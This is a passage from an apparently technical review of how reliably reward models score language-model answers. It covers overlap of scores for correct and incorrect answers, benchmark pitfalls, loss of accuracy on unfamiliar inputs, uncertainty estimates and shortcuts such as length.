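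The questions also differ depending on which language model wrote the answers. A stronger model almost always solves the easy questions, so the filter removes them and leaves harder ones. GPT-4o-mini's answers may be harder to score because its mistakes are more convincing or because its remaining questions are more difficult. Separating these explanations would require a set of questions that all four models sometimes get wrong.

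The filter concentrates the test on questions that are moderately difficult for the model that wrote the answers. The AUROCs in the table therefore don't show how well the scores would separate correct from incorrect answers on a typical mix of questions, many of which a good language model would answer correctly nearly every time.

### Grade-school mathematics

In May 2026, Pukdee and colleagues found that an existing reward model's scores for correct and incorrect answers overlapped substantially even on GSM8K, whose problems are far easier for language models than those in MATH. While preparing a test set for their own reward models, they sampled several answers to each GSM8K test question, scored them with the existing model and checked the final number in each answer against the key. A "non-trivial fraction" of correct answers scored below incorrect answers to the same question, but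 they don't give the figure.

They also don't name the reward model they used on GSM8K. It was probably from Skywork-Reward-V2, a recent family of reward models that does very well on benchmarks, because they used that family in their experiments on general questions. If so, the finding is more surprising than it would be for a weak reward model.

To build the test set, Pukdee and colleagues paired a randomly chosen correct answer with the highest-scoring incorrect answer to the same question. This makes the comparison much harder than pairing it with a random incorrect answer. If scores follow bell curves with an AUROC of 0.92, a correct answer scores higher than a random incorrect one 92% of the time, but higher than the best-scoring of four incorrect answers only about 79% of the time. We should therefore expect even a good reward model's scores to disagree with the labels on some of these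 pairs.

They then kept only the pairs in which the correct answer scored at least 2 points higher. The reward model therefore ranked every remaining pair correctly, but the score distributions of correct and incorrect answers still overlapped heavily. The averages were about 25 for correct answers and 15 for incorrect ones. With this 10-point gap, a 50% overlap would require a standard deviation of about 7.4 points within each group.

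The overlap that remains after filtering must come from some questions getting higher scores overall than others. The filtered plot therefore doesn't show whether the reward model can pick the right answer to a given question. The relevant evidence is that, before filtering, some correct answers scored below incorrect answers to the same question.

### How an error rate of 3% fits with heavy overlap

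In another study of mathematics problems, a reward model appeared to separate correct from incorrect answers almost perfectly. Dokmeci, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Diversification Methods In Alignment Enhance Math Performance In LLMs*, compared several reward models to choose one that would help build training data. Each reward model scored a language model's answer to each problem and the dataset's reference solution. The one they chose, Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward, scored an incorrect answer above the reference solution on 136 of 4,919 problems, an error rate of 2.76%.

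The main reason this figure is so low is its denominator, which counts every problem, including those the language model solved. On a solved problem this kind of error is impossible, because there is no incorrect answer to score too highly. The reported rate is really a product:

reported error = share of answers that are incorrect × share of incorrect answers that outscore the reference.

Dokmeci and colleagues give the full counts for GSM8K, which has 1,319 test problems. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct got 216 problems wrong, and Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward scored 43 of those wrong answers above the reference answer. The reported error rate is 3.3%, which is 43 out of all 1,319 problems. Counting only the 216 incorrect answers, we get a rate of 20%.

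Measuring error over all answers instead of only the incorrect ones can reverse a comparison. Another candidate reward model, URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B, had a reported error of 7.2% on answers by Mistral-7B and 6.1% on answers by Gemma-2-9B. But only 13% of Mistral's 752 incorrect answers outscored the reference, compared with 52% of Gemma's 153. The reported error was lower for Gemma only because far fewer of its answers were incorrect. For the 4,919 harder problems, Dokmeci and colleagues give only the overall rate, 2.76%. That would mean 14% of incorrect answers outscored the reference if a fifth of all answers were incorrect, or 28% if a tenth were.

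The comparison with a reference solution causes a second problem. The reference has a different author from the answer, and often a different style, so its score may be high or low for reasons unrelated to correctness. The effect is visible if we also count how often *correct* answers outscore the reference. These are the results for GSM8K answers by Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct:

| Reward model | Reported error | Incorrect answers above the reference | Correct answers above the reference |
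|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward | 3.3% | 20% | 63% |
| URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B | 3.4% | 20% | 33% |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 | 5.2% | 32% | 49% |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 12.2% | 67% | 97% |

The first two reward models have almost the same reported error. But Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward put correct answers above the reference 43 percentage points more often than incorrect ones, and for URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B the gap was only 13 points. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B looks by far the worst in the first column, mostly because it scored nearly everything the language model wrote above the reference. Its gap between correct and incorrect answers was 30 points, wider than that of its successor, v0.2, which has less than half the reported error. So the reported error depends heavily on how a reward model happens to score the reference solutions, and someone choosing a reward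 model to sort a language model's own answers could easily pick the wrong one. (The number of incorrect answers varies between rows, from 214 to 239, so the four reward models probably didn't score identical sets of answers.)

We can also roughly estimate the overlap from these counts if we assume that an answer's score minus its reference's score follows a bell curve, with equal spread for correct and incorrect answers. If 63% of correct answers and 20% of incorrect answers are above zero, the means are about 1.18 standard deviations apart, which gives an AUROC of about 0.80 and an overlap of about 55%. A reward model can therefore have an error rate of 3% by one definition even though its scores for correct and incorrect answers overlap by more than half, so the two studies of GSM8K don't contradict each other.

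The low error rate did little harm in the study because Dokmeci and colleagues used a separate check to sort answers into correct and incorrect. They used the reward model only to find the highest-scoring answer in each group. Overlap could have affected their results much more if they had sorted the answers by score.

### Factual errors and newer reward models

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tested more recent reward models on questions that mostly came from real conversations with chatbots. Each question in the sections on factuality, mathematics and precise instructions has one correct answer and three incorrect ones. A reward model gets credit only if it gives the correct answer the highest score, so guessing earns 25%.

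The factuality part has 475 questions. Some of its wrong answers contain mistakes that language models made on their own, and others come from language models told to make subtle errors. One answer about the rules of cricket, for example, is largely accurate but mentions a non-existent "bat-smacking bonus". Two language models checked each answer independently, and the researchers used it only if both gave the same verdict, so an answer with an error that both missed would be labelled correct. These labels are less certain than those for mathematics, where people verified every example, or for precise instructions, where a program checks rules such as "Answer without the letter u".

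| Scorer | Factuality | Mathematics | Precise instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 84.6% | 77.6% | 66.3% |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct-RM-RB2 | 81.3% | 69.9% | 41.9% |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 73.7% | 70.5% | 40.3% |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 69.9% | 62.8% | 42.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, prompted to judge | 75.5% | 89.8% | 61.9% |

These percentages are not directly comparable with pairwise accuracy, but they set limits on it. When the correct answer ranks first, it outscores all three incorrect answers. When it doesn't, it can still outscore up to two of them. A score of 77.6% therefore implies a pairwise accuracy between 77.6% and 92.5%. If scores follow bell curves and all questions are equally hard, the best estimate of pairwise accuracy for Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B is about 90% on mathematics and 93% on factuality. The scores of correct and incorrect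 answers to the same question would then overlap by about 37% and 29%, respectively, a large improvement on anything in the 2024 table.

Some of the apparent improvement comes from the benchmark. Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B appears in both tests, and its pairwise accuracy on MATH in PPE was 0.70. Under the same assumptions, that accuracy would put the correct answer first among four about 47% of the time. The model did so for 62.8% of the mathematics questions in RewardBench 2, so those answers seem easier to separate, possibly because they come from a pool of 20 language models. If the correct answer to a question often comes from a stronger model than the incorrect ones, a reward model can identify it by general signs of quality. PPE prevents this by taking all the answers to a question from one language model.

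RewardBench 2 also includes 102 questions with several correct answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". A model's score on this set depends on whether every correct answer outscores every incorrect one, which means zero overlap within the question, and on whether the gap between correct and incorrect answers is larger than the gap between the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring correct answers. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, the top model on the benchmark overall, scored 81.2 on this set, and several lower-ranked models scored higher, up to 90.6. Even on very simple questions, reward models sometimes score two equally correct answers further apart than a correct and an incorrect one. Pairwise accuracy would not show this, since it ignores the size of the gaps.

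### Better judgement, or training data closer to the test?

Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B and Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B are the same size and belong to the same family of language models. The newer one scored about 15 percentage points higher on both factuality and mathematics, and 24 points higher on precise instructions. More parameters can't explain this, so the improvement must come largely from the training data and method. Better data could help by teaching the model to recognise errors in general, or by supplying examples that happen to resemble the benchmark.

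Malik and colleagues ran a more controlled comparison by training their own reward models on two sets of preference pairs. The Tulu set has 270,000 pairs labeled by GPT-4o, and the Skywork set has 80,000 pairs selected from existing datasets. This Skywork set is the training data for the first Skywork reward models, not V2. Starting from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the best reward model trained on Tulu data scored 75.4% on factuality, and the best one trained on Skywork data scored 62.5%. The order reversed on a part of the benchmark that tests whether answers stay on topic, with 76.2% for Tulu and 92.3% for Skywork.

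A reward model's score on factual errors can thus change by 13 points with no change in the underlying language model. This probably doesn't reflect a difference in general judgement, since neither dataset gave better results on every kind of task. The Tulu data may have an advantage on factuality because a language model labelled it, and language models also labelled the answers in the factuality test as accurate or inaccurate. A reward model trained on Tulu data could have learned the features that such labels depend on. Training on both datasets together gave the best average score for every language model on which the researchers tried each dataset alone and both together, which suggests that covering more kinds of error matters more than either dataset's quality.

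In mathematics, by contrast, the choice of language model mattered more than the choice of dataset. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the two datasets gave 63.9% and 66.7%. A reward model built on Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, which is strong at mathematics, reached 71.6%, while one built on Llama 3.1 70B Instruct reached 69.9%. With only 183 questions, the standard error of each score is over three points, so these two are effectively level. If size were what counted, the Llama model should have been clearly ahead, since it is ten times larger. The natural explanation is that a reward model can detect a mistake in a derivation more easily if the underlying language model could have solved the problem. That is a gain in judgement, but it comes from the language model's earlier training rather than the preference pairs.

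PPE takes its correctness questions from widely used tests, and Malik and colleagues point out that this risks contamination, meaning that the questions or close copies may have been in a model's training data. In RewardBench 2, about 70% of the prompts were previously unreleased questions from users, and the researchers checked for overlap with twenty common evaluations. Leading reward models scored at least 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on the original RewardBench, which asked for a choice between two answers. Contamination may explain some of this drop, but adding two more wrong answers also lowers scores. Under the bell-curve assumption, a reward model with a pairwise accuracy of 92% would score the correct answer highest of four only 82% of the time.

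Two findings give better reason to suspect that developers had tuned reward models to the original RewardBench. First, scores on the old and new versions agreed less closely for other developers' reward models than for the ones Malik and colleagues trained. Second, in 2024 Frick and colleagues used nine leading reward models to train copies of one language model, then asked people to compare the results. Reward models with higher RewardBench scores tended to produce language models that people liked less, whereas average AUROC on PPE's correctness questions had a clear positive correlation with people's preferences. Both correlations are tentative because they come from only nine reward models, but the negative one is what tuning to RewardBench would produce.

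PPE and RewardBench 2 rank reward models in nearly the same order. Among 17 reward models that Malik and colleagues trained, the correlation between scores on the two benchmarks was 0.95. This makes it unlikely that familiar questions alone determine the ranking on PPE, at least for reward models with similar training. It is weaker evidence about Skywork-Reward-V2, which had different training data. The most direct test would be to have Skywork-Reward-V2 score answers to newly written questions, with all the answers to each question sampled from a single language model, as in PPE.

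## How much separation is lost when questions or answers differ from the training data?

On an unfamiliar task, a reward model can lose anywhere from almost none to all of its ability to tell better answers from worse ones. In the cleanest experiment, translating the answers out of English removed about 30% of a reward model's advantage over guessing, and translating the questions removed 9%. A reward model trained on Python programming kept roughly 70% of its possible advantage on US history questions. But some small changes to ordinary instructions left reward models no better than guessing. Developers can compute signals that detect some unfamiliar inputs, but these signals are much worse at identifying which answers a reward model has scored wrongly.

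Controlled experiments measure this loss by comparing familiar and unfamiliar versions of the same task. PPE and RewardBench 2 can't measure it because neither makes that comparison. However, most of the controlled experiments label answers by human preference or by whether they follow instructions, and only some label them by correctness.

### Translating the questions, the answers or both

LeVine and colleagues tested one reward model from the OpenAssistant project, built on DeBERTa, a small language model from 2021. The test data were pairs of summaries, similar to the reward model's training data, so the "question" was a text to summarise and the "answer" was a summary. They used software to translate the texts, the summaries or both into French, Spanish or German, and averaged the results over the three languages.

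| What they translated | Pairwise accuracy | Expected calibration error | Implied average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 72.3% | 14.5% | 87% |
| Questions | 70.3% | 10.8% | 81% |
| Answers | 65.7% | 20.0% | 86% |
| Both | 64.4% | 19.8% | 84% |

The last column is an estimate of average confidence, calculated by adding the calibration error to the accuracy. This assumes the reward model is overconfident in every bin, in which case the calibration error equals average confidence minus accuracy. Translating the answers lowered accuracy by almost seven points but estimated confidence by only one.

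Translating the questions lowered accuracy much less than translating the answers. LeVine and colleagues also replaced the questions with random words, and accuracy fell less than they expected. This low sensitivity to the questions is partly a weakness, because nobody can check whether a summary is faithful without the text it summarises. The reward model must therefore have ranked many pairs by features of the summaries alone, such as fluency. That works when the worse summary is badly written, but it can't detect a fluent summary that misreports its source.

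Some of the loss on translated answers may come from the translation software. The preference labels came from people who read the English summaries, and a poor translation could obscure the difference that made them prefer one summary over the other. The experiment used one small reward model and one task, so the exact percentages are weak evidence about current models.

LeVine and colleagues varied the size of the shift by randomly inserting, deleting or replacing words with increasing probability. When they changed a modest share of the words in the answers, accuracy dropped faster than confidence, so the reward model became more overconfident. When they changed most of the words, confidence dropped too, and calibration was better than on the original English. Better calibration here does not show that the model could separate better answers from worse ones, because a reward model that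 gives two near-gibberish answers similar scores is well calibrated but no better than guessing. It is also unclear whether the original preference labels still apply to such text. The translated answers behaved like answers with about 15% of their words changed, which is in the overconfident range.

(The survey by Liu and colleagues attributes the 65.7% accuracy to random word changes. In the original paper it is the result for translated answers.)

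### Moving to another task

Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)*, tested a much wider range of changes. They built 69 distribution shifts, each pairing a source dataset for training with a target dataset for testing. Their main reward model was based on LLaMA-30B, a language model with about 30 billion parameters. They trained it with LoRA, which adjusts a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged.

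Low accuracy on a target can have two causes. The reward model may have learned the wrong criterion from the source data, or the underlying language model may not know enough about the target subject. To separate them, Clymer and colleagues define

elicitation = S / T,

where S is accuracy on the target after training on the source, and T is the best accuracy on the target that any of their methods reached after training on examples of the target itself. They used at most 650 such examples, so that this training would draw out existing knowledge and not teach much that was new.

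For example, a reward model trained to evaluate Python programs had an accuracy of 84% on US history questions. Its elicitation, which is accuracy divided by T, was 87%, so T was about 97%. The 87% overstates how well the model did, because guessing would give an accuracy of 50% and so an elicitation of 52%. Measured above guessing, the model kept 34 of a possible 47 percentage points, or 72%, which is still a lot for a move from code to history. Training on ordinary Python also gave an elicitation of 96% on problems in a version of Python with altered syntax.

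Clymer and colleagues call these shifts "extreme" because source and target have little in common. They also built "probing" shifts, which test for a specific mistake. In one, the instruction asks for something simple but mentions that the responder would receive $100 for disobeying. After training on a mixture of general instructions and exam questions, the reward model scored blatantly disobedient answers higher than obedient ones. It also gave higher scores to accurate answers when the instructions explicitly asked for inaccurate ones, and to answers that repeated common misconceptions. The result on misconceptions matters most for correctness, because misconceptions are wrong answers that appear often in ordinary text.

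The reward models that transferred well across extreme shifts made these mistakes too. They must therefore have succeeded on history questions by learning something that usually correlates with following the instruction, rather than by learning to check whether an answer follows it.

Clymer and colleagues built a harder benchmark from 15 shifts on which standard training had not transferred well. They compared several ways of adapting the language model, and mass mean shift did best. This method finds the direction in the hidden representation that separates the average good answer from the average bad one, then scores new answers by their alignment with it. Even so, it did about as well as guessing, or worse, on 6 of the 15 shifts. Because the benchmark includes both extreme and probing shifts and was deliberately selected for hard cases, this result doesn't give the failure rate for probing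 shifts alone or for unfamiliar tasks in general.

| Method | Accuracy after training on the target itself | Average elicitation after training on the source |
|---|---|---|
| Mass mean shift | 86% | about 64% |
| LoRA | 94% | about 56% |
| Random guessing | 50% | about 51% |

We calculated the last column from the gains over an untrained baseline that Clymer and colleagues report. A developer who chose between the two methods by held-out accuracy on familiar data would have picked LoRA, which did worse than the other method on unfamiliar data.

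### Do reward models prefer predictable text?

Clymer and colleagues looked for a single explanation of the successes and failures, and considered perplexity, which measures how surprising a text is to a language model. Their untrained baseline picks whichever answer has the lower perplexity.

Across the 69 shifts, the trained reward model's accuracy had a correlation of 0.7 with the baseline's. The reward model picked the same answer as the baseline 70% of the time, but the right answer only 66% of the time. Its choices were therefore closer to "pick the more predictable answer" than to "pick the answer that follows the instruction", even though it was trained to do the latter. Questions that were too hard for the language model explain little of this pattern, because the reward model's accuracy hardly correlated with T.

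A preference for predictable text would explain both kinds of result. It leads to the right answer on history questions, where the correct answer is usually also the more predictable text, but to the wrong answer when a misconception is more common than the truth.

Reward models may learn to prefer predictable answers as a shortcut, because those answers were usually better in training. If so, they should rely on the shortcut more when it worked better on the source data. Clymer and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.2 between how well the shortcut worked on the source data and how much the reward model's mistakes overlapped with the baseline's on the target data, which they conclude casts doubt on this explanation. They suggest instead, with only weak evidence, that training more easily picks up features common in pretraining text, such as a helpful or agreeable persona. The resemblance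 between the reward model's choices and the baseline's is well supported, but its cause is unknown. Other cues that reward models learn, such as length, raise the same problem.

Increasing reward-model size from 3 to 30 billion parameters improved average accuracy on extreme shifts but not on probing ones, and the mistakes of larger models overlapped more with those of the perplexity baseline. The ranking of shifts by difficulty was stable across sizes, with a correlation of 0.90 between the 7- and 30-billion-parameter models and 0.95 between the 13- and 30-billion-parameter models. A developer can therefore use a small reward model to predict which shifts will probably be difficult for a larger one, at least within this range of sizes.

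These figures depend on the quality of the test data, much of which ChatGPT generated. For the extreme shifts, Clymer and colleagues prompted it to write bad answers that were hard to recognise. Such errors may differ from those a language model makes when asked for a correct answer. A student who checked samples from seven of the datasets agreed with 93.8% of the labels.

### Moving between preference datasets

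A reward model may also fail to transfer between two datasets that are meant to measure the same thing. Le, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, trained reward models on one dataset of helpfulness preferences and tested them on two others, with no further training. They did the same with three harmlessness datasets. The datasets differ in their questions, answer style and instructions to annotators.

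Their experiments concern weak-to-strong training, in which a small model teaches a larger one. This is a stand-in for people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. A small reward model (1 to 1.7 billion parameters) learns from half of the real labels. It then labels the other half of the data, and an 8-billion-parameter model learns from those labels. The table gives the larger model's gain over its small teacher in percentage points of pairwise accuracy:

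| Training method | Language models | Training data | Gain on the same dataset | Gain on another dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct use of the teacher's labels | Qwen | Anthropic Harmless | +1.5 | +0.5 (RAIL) |
| Labels based on written principles | Llama | HelpSteer3 | −15.7 | +10.0 (Anthropic Helpful) |
| Anchoring | Qwen | HelpSteer3 | +0.3 | −2.6 (Anthropic Helpful) |

In the second row, the larger model did far worse than its teacher on familiar data but far better on unfamiliar data, so a test on held-out HelpSteer3 questions would have ranked the two in the wrong order for use elsewhere. In the third row, the anchored model gained on familiar data and lost on unfamiliar data. The same model gained 4.7 points on UltraFeedback, a third helpfulness dataset, so a single reward model can transfer well to one dataset and badly to another.

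Anchoring is the method that Le and colleagues propose. Their hypothesis is that training on one dataset pulls the hidden representation towards features that are useful only there. They therefore add a penalty to the preference loss:

loss = preference loss + λ × D,

where D is the average squared distance between the hidden representations of the trained model and a frozen copy of the original, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. If the hypothesis is right, holding the representation in place should improve transfer. It often did. In one setting, anchoring raised the gain on an unfamiliar dataset from 0.6 to 4.4 points, and the method was best or tied for best in 41 of 60 comparisons. This supports the hypothesis but doesn't establish it, since a penalty of this kind can also help by limiting how closely the model fits its teacher's mistakes.

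A reward model may be less accurate on a new preference dataset because the new annotators want something different, not because the model has become worse at judging. One group may prefer an answer for its detail while another rejects it for its length, and no reward model could satisfy both without knowing which group is judging. The right answer to an arithmetic question, however, is the same in every dataset, so transfer between preference datasets may understate how well a reward model would transfer between tasks with checkable answers.

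### The same answers with a different request

In *RMGAP*, Zhou and Li (2026) kept the answers fixed and changed the question. They generated four answers to each of 1,097 prompts, varying the answers' formality, conciseness, technicality, objectivity and structure. Then they had a language model write a question for each answer that only that answer suited. In one set, where the answers define armed robbery, a terse, formal answer goes with a request for a precise legal definition, and a long, casual one with a request for a talk to teenagers.

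The benchmark tests preferences, not correctness. Zhou and Li checked the mathematics and code answers and kept only correct ones, so all four answers in those sets are right and differ only in style. They didn't compare the benchmark with training data, so it is an assumption that the questions are out-of-distribution for any particular reward model.

The design provides an exact test of whether a reward model uses the question. A model that scored only the answer would rank any two answers in the same order for both of the questions they answer, so it would be right for one question and wrong for the other. Its pairwise accuracy would be exactly 50%, and it would rank the right answer first of four exactly 25% of the time.

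Qwen3-235B, a general language model prompted to rank all four answers, put the right answer first 49.27% of the time, the highest rate among the 24 model configurations tested. The best of the trained reward models, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, reached 49.16% and had the highest pairwise accuracy, 69.97%. Under the bell-curve assumption, a model with 70% pairwise accuracy would put the right answer first about 47% of the time, so the two figures reflect the same level of ability. Zhou and Li instead treat the gap between 70% and 49% as a sign that reward models have extra trouble with several candidates.

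Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B had a pairwise accuracy of 68% on this benchmark, compared with an estimated 93% on the factuality questions in RewardBench 2. A reward model can therefore be good at recognising factual errors but much weaker at matching an answer to a request. This agrees with the translation experiment, in which scrambling the question did little harm because the reward model made limited use of the question.

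Zhou and Li also paraphrased each question twice. Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B ranked the four answers in the same order for all three wordings 58% of the time, and Qwen3-235B did so 16% of the time. Consistency alone doesn't make a reward model good, though, since one that ignored the question would rank them the same way 100% of the time.

### Can the scores reveal that an input is unfamiliar?

Developers could set unfamiliar inputs aside if they could detect them from the scores. LeVine and colleagues tried to detect such inputs with the energy score, a method from image classification.

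A classifier computes a number L_c, called a logit, for each possible class c and turns the logits into probabilities:

p_c = e^(L_c) / Z, where Z = Σ e^(L_c).

Dividing by Z makes the probabilities add up to 1 but discards the overall level of the logits. The energy score, −log Z, keeps that level. Training is expected to raise a class's logit for inputs that resemble the class, so an input that resembles no class should have low logits for every class, and therefore a small Z and a high energy.

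LeVine and colleagues treat the two answers in a pair as two classes and their scores as logits:

energy = −log(e^(r₁) + e^(r₂)).

Let r₁ be the higher score. Taking e^(r₁) out of the bracket gives

energy = −r₁ − log(1 + e^(−(r₁ − r₂))) = −r₁ + log σ(r₁ − r₂).

The last term is the logarithm of the reward model's confidence. Confidence lies between 0.5 and 1, so this term lies between −0.69 and 0. The energy score is therefore close to the negative of the higher score. Scores of 3 and 1 give an energy of −3.13, and scores of −1 and −3 give 0.87, although the confidence is 88% in both cases.

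A pair of bad answers to a familiar question also has low scores, so it looks unfamiliar. The energy also shifts with the question offset, which preference training doesn't determine. Training an ordinary classifier leaves a similar offset in its logits undetermined, but the energy score often works there anyway, so the method could still succeed in practice.

The energy had limited success in detecting the translated summaries. AUROC in the following table measures how well the energy separates translated pairs from English ones, not better answers from worse ones. The last column gives the false-positive rate, which by the usual convention is the share of unfamiliar pairs that pass as familiar when the cutoff accepts 95% of the familiar ones.

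| What they translated | AUROC | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 63.1% | 71.5% |
| Answers | 72.8% | 71.5% |
| Both | 77.1% | 60.2% |

Even in the best case, detection would miss three in five translated pairs, a poor result given that any language-identification program would catch the change at once. Detection improved as LeVine and colleagues changed more words at random, and the energy score did better than confidence alone. But the mildly unfamiliar inputs that make the reward model overconfident are harder to detect than the heavily scrambled ones, on which its confidence is already appropriately low.

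### Ensembles and other estimates of uncertainty

Another approach is to have the reward model estimate its own uncertainty. Researchers distinguish two kinds. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from inconsistent labels, as when annotators disagree about a joke, and more data doesn't remove it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of relevant training data, and it is the only kind that should rise on unfamiliar inputs.

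Lou, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-aware Reward Model*, estimate both aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. Their reward model outputs a mean and a variance for each of several attributes of an answer, such as helpfulness, and the variance represents aleatoric uncertainty. To estimate epistemic uncertainty, they trained three such models from different random starting points and took the largest gap between their scores. The training data was HelpSteer2, and the unfamiliar inputs were multiplications of large random numbers, such as 21343 × 39414. Both the variance and this gap were far larger on the multiplications than on familiar data.

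This comparison makes detection look easier than it is. Lou and colleagues took the familiar examples from the training set and chose ones with consistent ratings. The multiplications differ from those examples in subject, length and format, and contain no sentences. A fairer test would compare new questions of a familiar kind with new questions of a moderately unfamiliar kind.

The training loss also affects whether the variance reflects uncertainty. Lou and colleagues tried two losses. Training with the first maximised the probability of the observed ratings under the predicted distribution, and it kept the variance at a reasonable size. The second loss samples a score from the distribution and penalises its squared distance from the rating. Any spread increases that penalty on average, so training pushed the variance towards zero for every input. The model trained with the second loss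 was better at ranking answers but worse at estimating uncertainty.

Question offsets can also make the members of an ensemble seem to disagree more than they do about which answer is better, because each member has its own offset. Suppose three reward models give a good answer the scores 5, 1 and −3, and a bad answer 3, −1 and −5. The standard deviation of the good answer's scores is 4, even though all three models put it 2 points ahead. *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty* (2024) measured this with ten reward models trained under identical conditions. On a scale from 1 to 20, the median variance of a preferred answer's score ranged from 3.8 on chat questions to 5.1 on safety questions. The variance of the *difference* between the preferred and rejected answers' scores was smaller, averaging 2.4 on chat and 0.09 on reasoning. Much of the disagreement about single scores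 therefore cancels when the models compare two answers to the same question.

*RewardUQ* (2026) deals with offsets by adding a penalty that pulls the scores of each pair towards zero. It compares four methods:

- an ensemble of small output networks on top of one frozen language model
- an ensemble of LoRA adapters
- dropout, which switches off random parts of the network and measures how much the score changes
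- a Bayesian version of the usual single column of weights, which treats the weights as uncertain

The Bayesian method performed best in most settings but fell behind the ensemble of output networks on UltraFeedback data. The starting model and its size mattered more than the choice of method. The two methods that leave the language model frozen did much better when they started from an existing reward model than from a general language model. The paper runs all its tests on RewardBench and doesn't vary how unfamiliar the inputs are, so it can't show whether the uncertainty rises as inputs become less familiar.

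Two other papers looked for such a rise. *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* (2025) tested the two sources of uncertainty, inconsistent labels and out-of-distribution samples, in separate experiments. *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles* (2024) tracked an ensemble during reinforcement learning, which gradually moves a language model's answers away from its original ones. When the ensemble members were trained to differ from one another, the ensemble's uncertainty increased gradually during reinforcement learning.

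The members of an ensemble are usually built from the same language model and trained on the same preference pairs, so they can make the same mistakes. If every member has learned to favour confident-sounding answers, they will all favour a confident wrong answer, and their agreement will wrongly suggest that the score is reliable. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) reviews this work and concludes that ensembles improve robustness under distribution shift but do not fully remove exploitable blind spots.

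### An unfamiliar input is not the same as a wrong score

Suppose a detector of unfamiliar inputs worked perfectly. It would still not find most of the wrong scores, because reward models also make many mistakes on familiar inputs and get many unfamiliar ones right. In the appendix to their paper, Lou and colleagues list three multiplications as examples of unfamiliar data, each with an answer. All three answers are correct. The high uncertainty on such inputs marks them as unusual, and a developer who discarded uncertain answers would have discarded correct ones. (Liu and colleagues cite this experiment as evidence of inaccurate predictions as well as uncertain ones, but it compares no correct multiplications with incorrect ones.)

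The translation results give a rough estimate of how many of the reward model's mistakes an energy cutoff would catch among 1,000 pairs of summaries, 900 in English and 100 with both question and answers translated. A cutoff that accepts 95% of the English pairs flags 45 of them, along with 40 of the translated pairs. At the accuracies that LeVine and colleagues measured, the reward model ranks 249 English pairs and 36 translated pairs in the wrong order. If its mistakes are unrelated to the energy score within each group, about 27 of the 85 flagged pairs are in the wrong order. That is 31%, barely more than the 28.5% among all 1,000 pairs. Even a detector that flagged only the 100 translated pairs would catch just 36 of the 285 mistakes.

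The Bayesian method in *RewardUQ* shows the same distinction in its formula. The uncertainty of an answer with hidden representation z is

u = √(zᵀ H⁻¹ z), where H = Σ (z⁺ − z⁻)(z⁺ − z⁻)ᵀ + λI.

The sum runs over the training pairs, z⁺ and z⁻ are the representations of the preferred and rejected answers, and λI is a constant term that keeps H invertible. The uncertainty is large when z points in a direction along which the training pairs rarely differed. But swapping z⁺ and z⁻ leaves H unchanged. If someone reversed every label in the training data, the reward model would learn to prefer the worse answers, and its uncertainty estimates would stay exactly the same. (The full Bayesian formula also weights each pair by how close its two scores are. *RewardUQ* leaves the weights out to save computation, and they wouldn't change under a complete reversal either.)

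Researchers have to compare uncertainty with labels to find out whether it identifies wrong scores. *RewardUQ* does this by giving each score an interval and calling a ranking confident if the intervals of the two answers don't overlap. It then counts the confident rankings that are correct and those that are wrong. Suppose a reward model ranks 800 pairs correctly and 200 wrongly, and is confident in 600 (75%) of the correct rankings and 60 (30%) of the wrong ones. Its confident rankings are correct more often than the others, but 60 mistakes would still pass as reliable. The paper combines these two percentages with overall accuracy into one score. This combined score improved less and less as models grew, which the paper attributes to overconfidence in the larger models.

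In a similar comparison, Lou and colleagues removed the answers with the highest uncertainty on about 2,000 prompts from held-out validation data, and accuracy on the rest went up. Uncertainty was therefore related to mistakes on fairly familiar data. In the separate multiplication experiment, it was related to unfamiliarity. They didn't test whether uncertainty identifies the mistakes among unfamiliar inputs, which it would have to do for someone to trust the remaining scores on a new task.

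Labels from the new task are a more reliable guide than any of these signals. If someone can check 200 pairs and the true pairwise accuracy is about 70%, the estimate will usually be within about six points of it. For tasks that nobody can check, Clymer and colleagues propose measuring transfer on similar shifts where the answers are known. For instance, transfer from easy mathematics to university mathematics could be a guide to still harder problems. But in their own results, reward models that did well on the extreme shifts failed on the probing ones, so a similar shift has to include the specific way in which a wrong answer might look right on the new task.

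## What do the scores track besides correctness?

Reward-model scores also track length, formatting, expressions of confidence, agreement with the user and the writing styles of particular language models. These effects can outweigh correctness. On grade-school mathematics, one recent reward model scored a correct answer above an incorrect one 81% of the time, but only 56% of the time after researchers padded the correct answer. Developers can weaken some of these effects, occasionally with almost no downside, but a fix for one kind of question often causes new mistakes on another.

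### How a shortcut lowers the loss

Preference training teaches a reward model to use any feature that helps predict the labeler's choice, including features unrelated to correctness, which are called shortcuts. Length is the best-known example. *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) cites earlier work in which the longer answer won 56% to 63% of the time across open preference datasets.

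Suppose the longer answer wins 60% of the comparisons in a reward model's training data, and the model can measure only length. It minimizes its loss by scoring the longer answer log(0.6/0.4) = 0.41 points higher. Its average loss is then 0.673, compared with 0.693 if it gave every answer the same score. On new data, the same gap gives a loss of 0.714 if longer answers win half the time and 0.754 if they win 40% of the time. Ignoring length would give a lower loss in both cases, but the model can't learn this from the training data.

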